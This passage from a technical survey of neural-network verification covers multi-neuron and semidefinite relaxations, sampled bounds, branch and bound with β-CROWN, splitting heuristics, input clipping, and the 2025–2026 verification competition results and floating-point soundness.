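MiniMIP produced more than twice as many proofs as α-CROWN and took about 5.6 times as long. It builds on the same α-CROWN code, so the extra proofs come from the added mixed-integer step. The time ratio is a poor guide to current practice because everything ran on CPUs, and α-CROWN gets much of its speed from GPUs. MiniMIP produced 195 more proofs than PRIMA in total, but only 25 more on the largest network.

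### Relaxing several ReLUs together

Separate upper lines for s₁ and s₂ must cover the case s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 2, where the two ReLUs add up to 5, even though no input produces this pair.

A verifier can exclude the pair by bounding combinations of the two neurons. Their difference s₁ − s₂ equals 2y₂, which lies in [0, 2]. Their sum s₁ + s₂ equals 2(y₁ − y₀), which lies in [−4, 4]. Back-substitution finds both ranges as it would for a single neuron. Together, the two ranges restrict (s₁, s₂) to a tilted rectangle with corners at (2, 2), (3, 1), (−1, −3) and (−2, −2).

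At the first two corners the ReLUs add up to 4, and at the other two they add up to 0. This gives the joint constraint

ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂) ≤ ½(s₁ + s₂) + 2,

which is exact at all four corners. It also holds inside the rectangle, because the left side is convex and the right side is linear, so the left side could exceed the right inside only if it also did so at some corner.

The output bound is now

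s₀ + ½(s₁ + s₂) + 2 = 2y₁ + 2 ≤ a − b + 4 ≤ 6.

One constraint on two ReLUs removes the entire error of 0.6. If the verifier had kept the slopes of the separate lines, 0.6 and 0.4, the smallest valid offset on the rectangle would have been 2 instead of 2.4, and the output bound would have been 6.2, the same as DeepMIP's.

Shmuel and Katz trace verifiers that compute joint constraints for all neurons to k-ReLU (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019) and PRIMA (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2022). PRIMA approximates the convex hull of the possible inputs and outputs of a group of neurons, as the rectangle and its constraint did for two ReLUs above.

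The groups have to be small because the number of constraints grows exponentially. Shmuel and Katz's constraints combine the ReLUs of a group with weights of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵈ combinations for a group of d ReLUs. One has only zero weights, and 2d involve a single ReLU, which the ordinary lines already cover. This leaves 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 joint combinations, or 4, 20 and 72 for groups of two, three and four. The number of on/off patterns also doubles with each added ReLU.

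### Choosing a few neurons to group

Shmuel and Katz's method, partial multi-neuron relaxation, adds joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. It starts with ordinary DeepPoly bounds and scores each unstable neuron by estimating how wide the output range would remain if the neuron were restricted to one linear piece of its activation function at a time. It then selects the highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

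For each joint constraint, the verifier fixes the coefficients and uses gradient steps to find a valid offset. It then repeats the search for each combination of linear pieces. Two ReLUs have four combinations, since each can be on or off. Both functions are exactly linear within each combination, so the search may find a smaller offset there. The verifier keeps the loosest of the four offsets so that the constraint holds in every case. Finally, it adds the constraints to linear programs that tighten the neurons' ranges, and can then select another group.

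In a small example from the paper, the verifier has to prove that an output is never negative. DeepPoly's lower bound of −0.15 is too low to prove this. Twelve joint constraints covering all the unstable neurons raise the bound to 0.1, as do eight constraints on just two of those neurons.

Shmuel and Katz built the method into Marabou, a complete verifier, and used it only for the first round of bounds. They tested it on 344 robustness claims about six digit classifiers, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per claim. Marabou settled 202 claims with DeepPoly's bounds alone and 301 with the partial method. (The text credits the DeepPoly version with 156 claims about piecewise linear networks, but the paper's table gives 174, which agrees with the total of 202.)

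Of the 99 additional claims, 65 concern one network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs each. On a network that combines ReLU, sign and max functions, the partial method settled no more claims than DeepPoly.

A version that added joint constraints for nearly all the unstable neurons settled only 94 claims, mainly because it ran out of time. But it did best on one network, where it settled all 36 claims and the partial method settled 29. Extra constraints can therefore help if the verifier has time to compute them. Shmuel and Katz wrote this version themselves and did not run PRIMA, so the experiment does not show how the partial method compares with PRIMA.

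### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way to track how neurons depend on each other is to include their products. h = ReLU(z) is equivalent to h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0. A semidefinite relaxation puts the constant 1, the inputs and the neurons into one vector v and introduces a matrix M that stands for v vᵀ, the table of all their pairwise products. The third condition is then linear in the entries of M.

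Requiring M to equal v vᵀ would make the problem as hard as the original, so the relaxation requires only that M be positive semidefinite, meaning that wᵀMw is nonnegative for every vector w. This makes the problem convex and still links every pair of neurons, which separate triangles do not. The size of M makes the problem difficult to solve. With 1,000 inputs and neurons in total, M has about a million entries, and the solver has to keep the whole matrix positive semidefinite. *Fast and Complete* cites three verification methods of this type, from 2018 to 2020, but notes that tight relaxations generally need more computation and memory.

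### Hidden ranges estimated from samples

All the bounds so far hold for every input in the region. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) gives up some of this certainty to get tighter ranges for the hidden neurons. The method runs the network on random inputs from the region and records the lowest and highest value of each pre-activation. It then draws the relaxation lines over these sampled ranges and back-substitutes as usual.

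Because sampled ranges can be too narrow, the soundness proof no longer applies, and a statistical argument takes its place. Consider the 1% of inputs that give a neuron its lowest values. If at least one sample is among them, at most 1% of inputs can fall below the sampled minimum. The probability that n independent samples all miss this group is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 1% at n = 459. In general,

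n ≥ ln(1 − ψ) / ln R

samples are enough to conclude, with confidence ψ, that at least a share R of the inputs lies above the sampled minimum.

Marzari and colleagues apply this formula to both ends of the range at once, which is slightly too optimistic because inputs can fall outside at either end. The probability that the range between the lowest and highest of n samples covers at least a fraction R of the inputs is 1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ. For R = 0.99 and 459 samples, this probability is about 94.4%. Reaching 99% requires 662 samples.

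A network needs many more samples, because the ranges of all its m neurons must hold together. The formula in the paper becomes

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

For 1,000 neurons with ψ and R both at 0.99, this gives about 1.15 million samples per neuron, and the proof assumes a separate set of samples for each neuron.

Even then, the output bound is only shown, with 99% confidence, to hold for at least 99% of the inputs. A counterexample may exist among the rest, which tend to be extreme inputs. Suppose, for example, that a pre-activation is the sum of 784 pixel changes, each between −ε and ε. Its true maximum is 784ε, when every pixel changes by ε. Random changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only about 16ε, and the highest of a million samples is likely to be near 80ε. The sampled range is then about a tenth as wide as the true one. Using it can make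 the output bound much tighter, but it leaves out the extreme inputs that an adversarial attack would search for.

Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that the share of inputs outside a range does not measure how far outside those inputs lie. They add two results from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima and minima, to estimate how far the true minimum may lie from the sampled one.

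They report certified radii, each holding with at least 99% confidence, that are up to 3.31 and 2.26 times as large as those of two earlier probabilistic methods, and up to 3.62 times as large as those of worst-case verifiers. The last figure compares a probabilistic statement with a proof, so it doesn't show that sampling gives better bounds for the same guarantee. They present the method as a complement to formal verification, for claims that the best formal verifiers neither prove nor disprove.

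## Backward bounds inside complete verifiers

A verifier can also get below the limit of 6.6 by splitting the problem into cases and computing an ordinary backward bound for each. In the running example, splitting one ReLU lowers the upper bound to 6.4, and splitting a second gives the exact maximum of 6. The strongest complete verifiers work this way, computing a fast, fairly loose bound many times, sometimes more than a billion times for one property, instead of one very tight bound.

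### Branch and bound

This method, branch and bound, keeps a list of open cases. At first, the list contains only the whole input region. The verifier then repeats four steps:

1. Take a case from the list and bound the output over it.
2. If the bound proves the claim for this case, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the case. If one of them violates the claim, stop and report it as a counterexample.
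4. If none does, split the case in two and add both halves to the list.

The verifier has proved the claim once no subproblems remain on its list. A split can halve the interval of one input or fix an unstable ReLU as on in one subproblem and off in the other. Splitting inputs works well for networks with few inputs, such as the collision-avoidance networks, which have five. For image networks, verifiers usually split ReLUs.

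To prove that the output of the running example stays below 6.5, the verifier needs a tighter upper bound than 6.6. It therefore splits the ReLU on s₂, whose range is [−3, 2], into the cases s₂ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≤ 0. Before the split, the upper line 0.4(s₂ + 3) is 1.2 above the ReLU at s₂ = 0. After the split, the ReLU equals s₂ in the first case and 0 in the second, so neither case needs a relaxation.

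If s₂ ≥ 0, the backward pass gives

output ≤ s₀ + 0.6(s₁ + 2) + s₂ = −0.6y₀ + 2.6y₁ − 0.4y₂ + 1.2 ≤ 1.3a − 1.3b + 3.8,

which is at most 6.4. If s₂ ≤ 0, it gives

output ≤ s₀ + 0.6(s₁ + 2) = 0.4y₀ + 1.6y₁ + 0.6y₂ + 1.2 ≤ a − 0.6b + 0.3c + 3.5,

which is at most 5.4. Both bounds are below 6.5, which proves the claim.

To find the exact maximum, the verifier also splits s₁ in the first case. With both ReLUs on, the upper bound is 6. With s₁ off and s₂ on, it is 4. The largest bound among the three remaining cases is 6, which is the true maximum. The verifier finds it without checking all 32 activation patterns.

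A complete verifier may have to check as many as 2ᵏ cases for a network with k unstable ReLUs, and no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

### Split constraints in the backward pass

When a verifier splits on a ReLU and fixes it as on, the ReLU becomes linear and its pre-activation is constrained to be non-negative. Plain back-substitution ignores this constraint, which can make a bound looser.

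Suppose the verifier splits the first-layer ReLU on a − b and needs a lower bound on s₁ in the case where it is on. Now y₁ = a − b, so the backward pass gives

s₁ ≥ −(0.5a + 0.5b + 1) + (a − b) = 0.5a − 1.5b − 1.

The minimum over the box is −3, at a = −1 and b = 1, whereas the bound before the split was −2. At this input a − b = −2, so the input does not belong to this case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add the missing constraint to the backward pass. Since a − b is at least zero in this case, the verifier can subtract β(a − b) from a lower bound for any β ≥ 0, and the result is still a lower bound:

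s₁ ≥ (0.5 − β)a + (β − 1.5)b − 1.

With β = 0.5, this becomes −b − 1, which is at least −2. That is the exact minimum in this case.

The number β is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty for leaving the case. In the general recursion for a lower bound, the verifier subtracts a multiplier from the coefficient v_{k,i} of each neuron fixed as on and adds one for each neuron fixed as off. For an upper bound, it reverses the signs. It then multiplies by W_k as usual, so each split adds almost no computation to a pass. Gradient steps tune the multipliers together with the lower slopes that α-CROWN optimizes. Any nonnegative multipliers give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop tuning them early.

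If the hidden ranges stay fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program with triangle relaxations and split constraints. A method that ignores the split constraints may be incomplete, because some combinations of splits contain no input and the method may fail to discard them even after fixing every ReLU. Wang and colleagues report that optimizing the multipliers eliminates many of these empty cases.

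### Why a fast bound beats a tight one

With fixed ranges, a linear programming solver finds the best such bound directly, but it usually runs on a CPU. A GPU can run back-substitution on thousands of cases at once.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) compared its own solver with the commercial solver Gurobi inside its branch-and-bound program. Even when stopped after ten iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, while the paper's solver took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics card. The average errors were similar, at 0.0007 for Gurobi and 0.00085 for the paper's solver.

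A looser bound may force the verifier to split more often. Three extra splits along every branch would multiply the number of cases by eight, but a method several hundred times as fast per case would still finish first. Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with β-CROWN was up to 1,000 times as fast as versions based on linear programs.

### Choosing what to split

Whether a split helps can depend on which ReLU the verifier splits. In the running example, s₁ and s₂ have equally wide ranges and triangles of equal area. If the verifier splits s₁ first, the bound in the on case is still 6.6.

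BaBSR, a common rule for choosing splits, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) takes the best few candidates from BaBSR, computes bounds for the two subproblems each would create, and picks the split with the best bounds. FSB usually finds better splits than BaBSR but takes more computation per split.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, choose which ReLU to split by using the input where the linear bound is worst. In the running example, this input is a = 1, b = −1 and c = 1, where the bound reaches 6.6. The verifier runs the network on this input and measures how far each ReLU's upper line lies above its true value. The upper line for s₁ is exact, but the line for s₂ gives 1.6 instead of 1. The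 verifier scores each ReLU by multiplying its error by the size of the neuron's coefficient in the bound. Only s₂ scores above zero, so the verifier splits it.

The score leaves out errors from lower lines because α-CROWN can reduce them by changing the slopes. The upper line changes only if the neuron's range changes. On one photograph classifier, including the lower-line errors raised the average number of branches from 578 to 43,855 on the claims that both versions settled.

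The table gives the average number of branches and the average time per claim for the three rules, all inside α,β-CROWN.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues' rule | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| Photographs, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
| Photographs, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
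| Digits | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

The new rule needed fewer branches on average than BaBSR on two of the four networks. On the wide network, it needed no more branches than BaBSR for 83% of the claims, but a few very hard claims raised its average. FSB needed the fewest branches on every network and was the fastest on three of them.

### Splitting along a hyperplane

An input split normally divides one coordinate at a time, which can fail even on a tiny network. For example, max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x) never exceeds 1 when both inputs are in [0, 1], but these splits can't prove it. In a small square of width w at the corner (1, 1), y − x ranges over [−w, w], so the ReLU's upper line bounds the output by (x + y + w)/2, which reaches 1 + w/2. This is above 1 however small the square is.

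*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) splits along the line y = x instead. Its tool, DCut, takes the neuron's linear bounds in terms of the inputs and introduces new input coordinates, one of them proportional to y − x. A linear program over the inputs alone finds the ranges of these coordinates. The output is y on the side of the line where the ReLU is on, and x on the side where it is off. Both outputs are at most 1, so a single split is enough.

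Neurons in deeper layers usually have different lower and upper functions. DCut then needs up to three cases: the lower function is at least zero, the upper function is at most zero, or neither holds. The ReLU may still be unstable in the third case, so the method does not always terminate.

On the collision-avoidance networks, DCut needed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of instances. In one instance, it proved the property with 17,532 verified subproblems, compared with 621,592 for ReluVal. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of instances, because each split requires solving linear programs. DCut also uses the tighter ReLU lines from Neurify, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduction comes from the hyperplanes.

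### Constraints across neurons

Instead of adding more cases, a verifier can add constraints that link several neurons, called cutting planes. One example is the joint constraint from the previous section,

ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂) ≤ ½(s₁ + s₂) + 2.

The verifier can add the cutting plane to the backward pass with a multiplier β, just as it adds a split constraint. It adds β times the right side minus the left side to the upper bound, which is sound because this difference is never negative. In the running example, the bound becomes 6.6 − 0.6β for β between 0 and 1, so β = 1 gives the exact maximum of 6 without a split. A cutting plane that holds over the whole region also holds in every case, so the verifier can reuse it throughout the search. GCP-CROWN and its successor BICCOS add cutting planes to β-CROWN in this general way.

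### Clipping the input region

A failed bound may still prove the claim for most of the region. The upper bound in the running example was a − b + 0.1c + 4.5. It is below 6.5, and therefore proves the claim, except where

a − b + 0.1c ≥ 2.

Since b is at least −1 and c is at most 1, this requires a ≥ 0.9. It likewise requires b ≤ −0.9 and c ≥ 0. The verifier can clip the box to these ranges, which leaves 1/800 of its volume. If it recomputes all the bounds there, five of the six ReLUs are stable and the upper bound is 6, which proves the claim without a split.

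Clip-and-Verify applies this idea throughout branch and bound. It takes constraints from the output bound, as here, or from ReLU splits, using linear functions that the verifier has already computed. Earlier implementations of β-CROWN usually reused the original hidden ranges for every subproblem because updating them took too long.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the box and evaluates the stored linear functions of the hidden neurons on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes about 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a full recomputation.

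Complete clipping keeps the exact constraint instead of replacing the clipped region by a box. To bound a neuron's linear function p·x + r from below when g·x + h ≤ 0, it solves

max over β ≥ 0 of ( min over x in the box of (p + βg)·x + r + βh ).

The inner minimum is a piecewise linear function of β, and its slope changes only where an entry of p + βg crosses zero. In the earlier bound on s₁, this happened at β = 0.5 and β = 1.5. Sorting these values is enough to find the best β. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time.

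On a benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. The total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds, because each subproblem took longer. On another benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while relaxed clipping lowered it to 1,194 seconds.

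Clipping helped most on a very hard property of a controller for a simulated quadrotor. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping took 58 hours and 2.6 billion subproblems, and complete clipping took 22 hours and 1.1 billion. Even with a good bound and about 14,000 subproblems processed per second, exponential growth in the number of subproblems can make verification take a day.

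Zhou and colleagues compared clipping and cutting planes on the same hardware for image classifiers, where the verifier splits ReLUs. The table gives the number of robustness claims proved, and its last column gives an upper limit on how many could be true.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | With BICCOS | With clipping | With both | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 29 |
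| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 63 | 64 | 72 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 121 | 126 | 131 | 168 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 138 | 140 | 144 | 157 |

The two methods work best together, but between 2 and 37 claims per benchmark are still open.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The annual competition compares complete tools on common problems. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing. The organizers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and teams choose between cloud machines of equal cost.

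α,β-CROWN won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It won again in 2026, with 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 and PyRAT third with 1,813.6.

The three tools use different bounds. α,β-CROWN combines optimized slopes, split multipliers, cutting planes and, since 2025, clipping. For smaller networks, it also uses a mixed-integer solver. Vibecheck combines zonotopes, optimized slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics card. Its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. PyRAT uses several kinds of zonotopes and splits either inputs or ReLUs. NeuralSAT, which placed fourth in 2026, uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that records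 combinations of decisions that have already failed so that the search can avoid them.

In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92% and PyRAT 79%. About a third of the instances concern the same sentence classifier, which has only about 4,000 parameters, so these totals are weak evidence about larger networks. The table covers some of the benchmarks and includes SuperSimple, a baseline that searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching.

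| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% | 76.2% |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 49.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% | none |
| cifar100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% | 16.5% |
| Classifiers trained for certification | not listed | 60 | 63.3% | 55.0% | 26.7% | 18.3% |
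| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% | none |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every instance on the largest network in the table but left 77 of 200 unsolved on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. Difficulty also depends on the region, the architecture and how the organizers chose the instances. For the classifiers trained for certification, the organizers deliberately included 18 claims that α,β-CROWN had not settled in 1,000 seconds.

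### Why the ranking does not compare bounds

A tool's rank depends on much more than its bounding method. Of the instances α,β-CROWN solved, 1,182 had counterexamples, which good attacks can find without any bounds. On the traffic-sign benchmark, all 36 instances it solved had counterexamples.

Incorrect answers can also change the verifiers' ranking. NeuralSAT solved 89.2% of the sentence-classifier instances, but 86 incorrect answers reduced its score there to zero. It gave 94 incorrect answers in total. If it had returned "unknown" in those cases, it would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT without any change to its bounds.

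SuperSimple's results show more clearly what branching adds. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982. On a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 claims and α,β-CROWN proved 121, so branching was hardly needed. On the collision-avoidance networks, SuperSimple proved 54 and α,β-CROWN proved 139. The comparison is still imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card. Tests that change one component inside one tool, like those of cutting planes and clipping above, isolate that component's effect much better.

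The scoring also can't confirm most proofs. A tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the competition had no way to check them. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

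### Floating-point soundness

Rounding errors can invalidate a proof that is sound in real arithmetic. In single precision, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 because the format can't represent 100,000,001, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that add numbers in different orders can therefore compute slightly different outputs for the same network and input. Rounding can also push a computed lower bound above the true minimum, so a verifier can accept a proof that should have failed when the margin is tiny.

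The competition has to decide what counts as a counterexample despite these differences. Earlier editions accepted small violations of the input and output constraints. This effectively relaxed the problem, so one tool could prove the original claim while another found a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both answers could count as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the claim without any tolerance, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates the claim only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result can't disprove another tool's proof. Two tools can therefore both earn points for opposite answers when the output is very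 close to the limit. The fixed environment makes the verdict reproducible, but it computes with finite precision, and another computer might give a different result.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or by storing coefficients as small intervals, as GPUPoly does. In their 2026 description of PyRAT, its developers claim floating-point soundness only for runs on CPUs. PyRAT ran in that year's competition on a machine with a GPU, so the guarantee may not cover all of its results.
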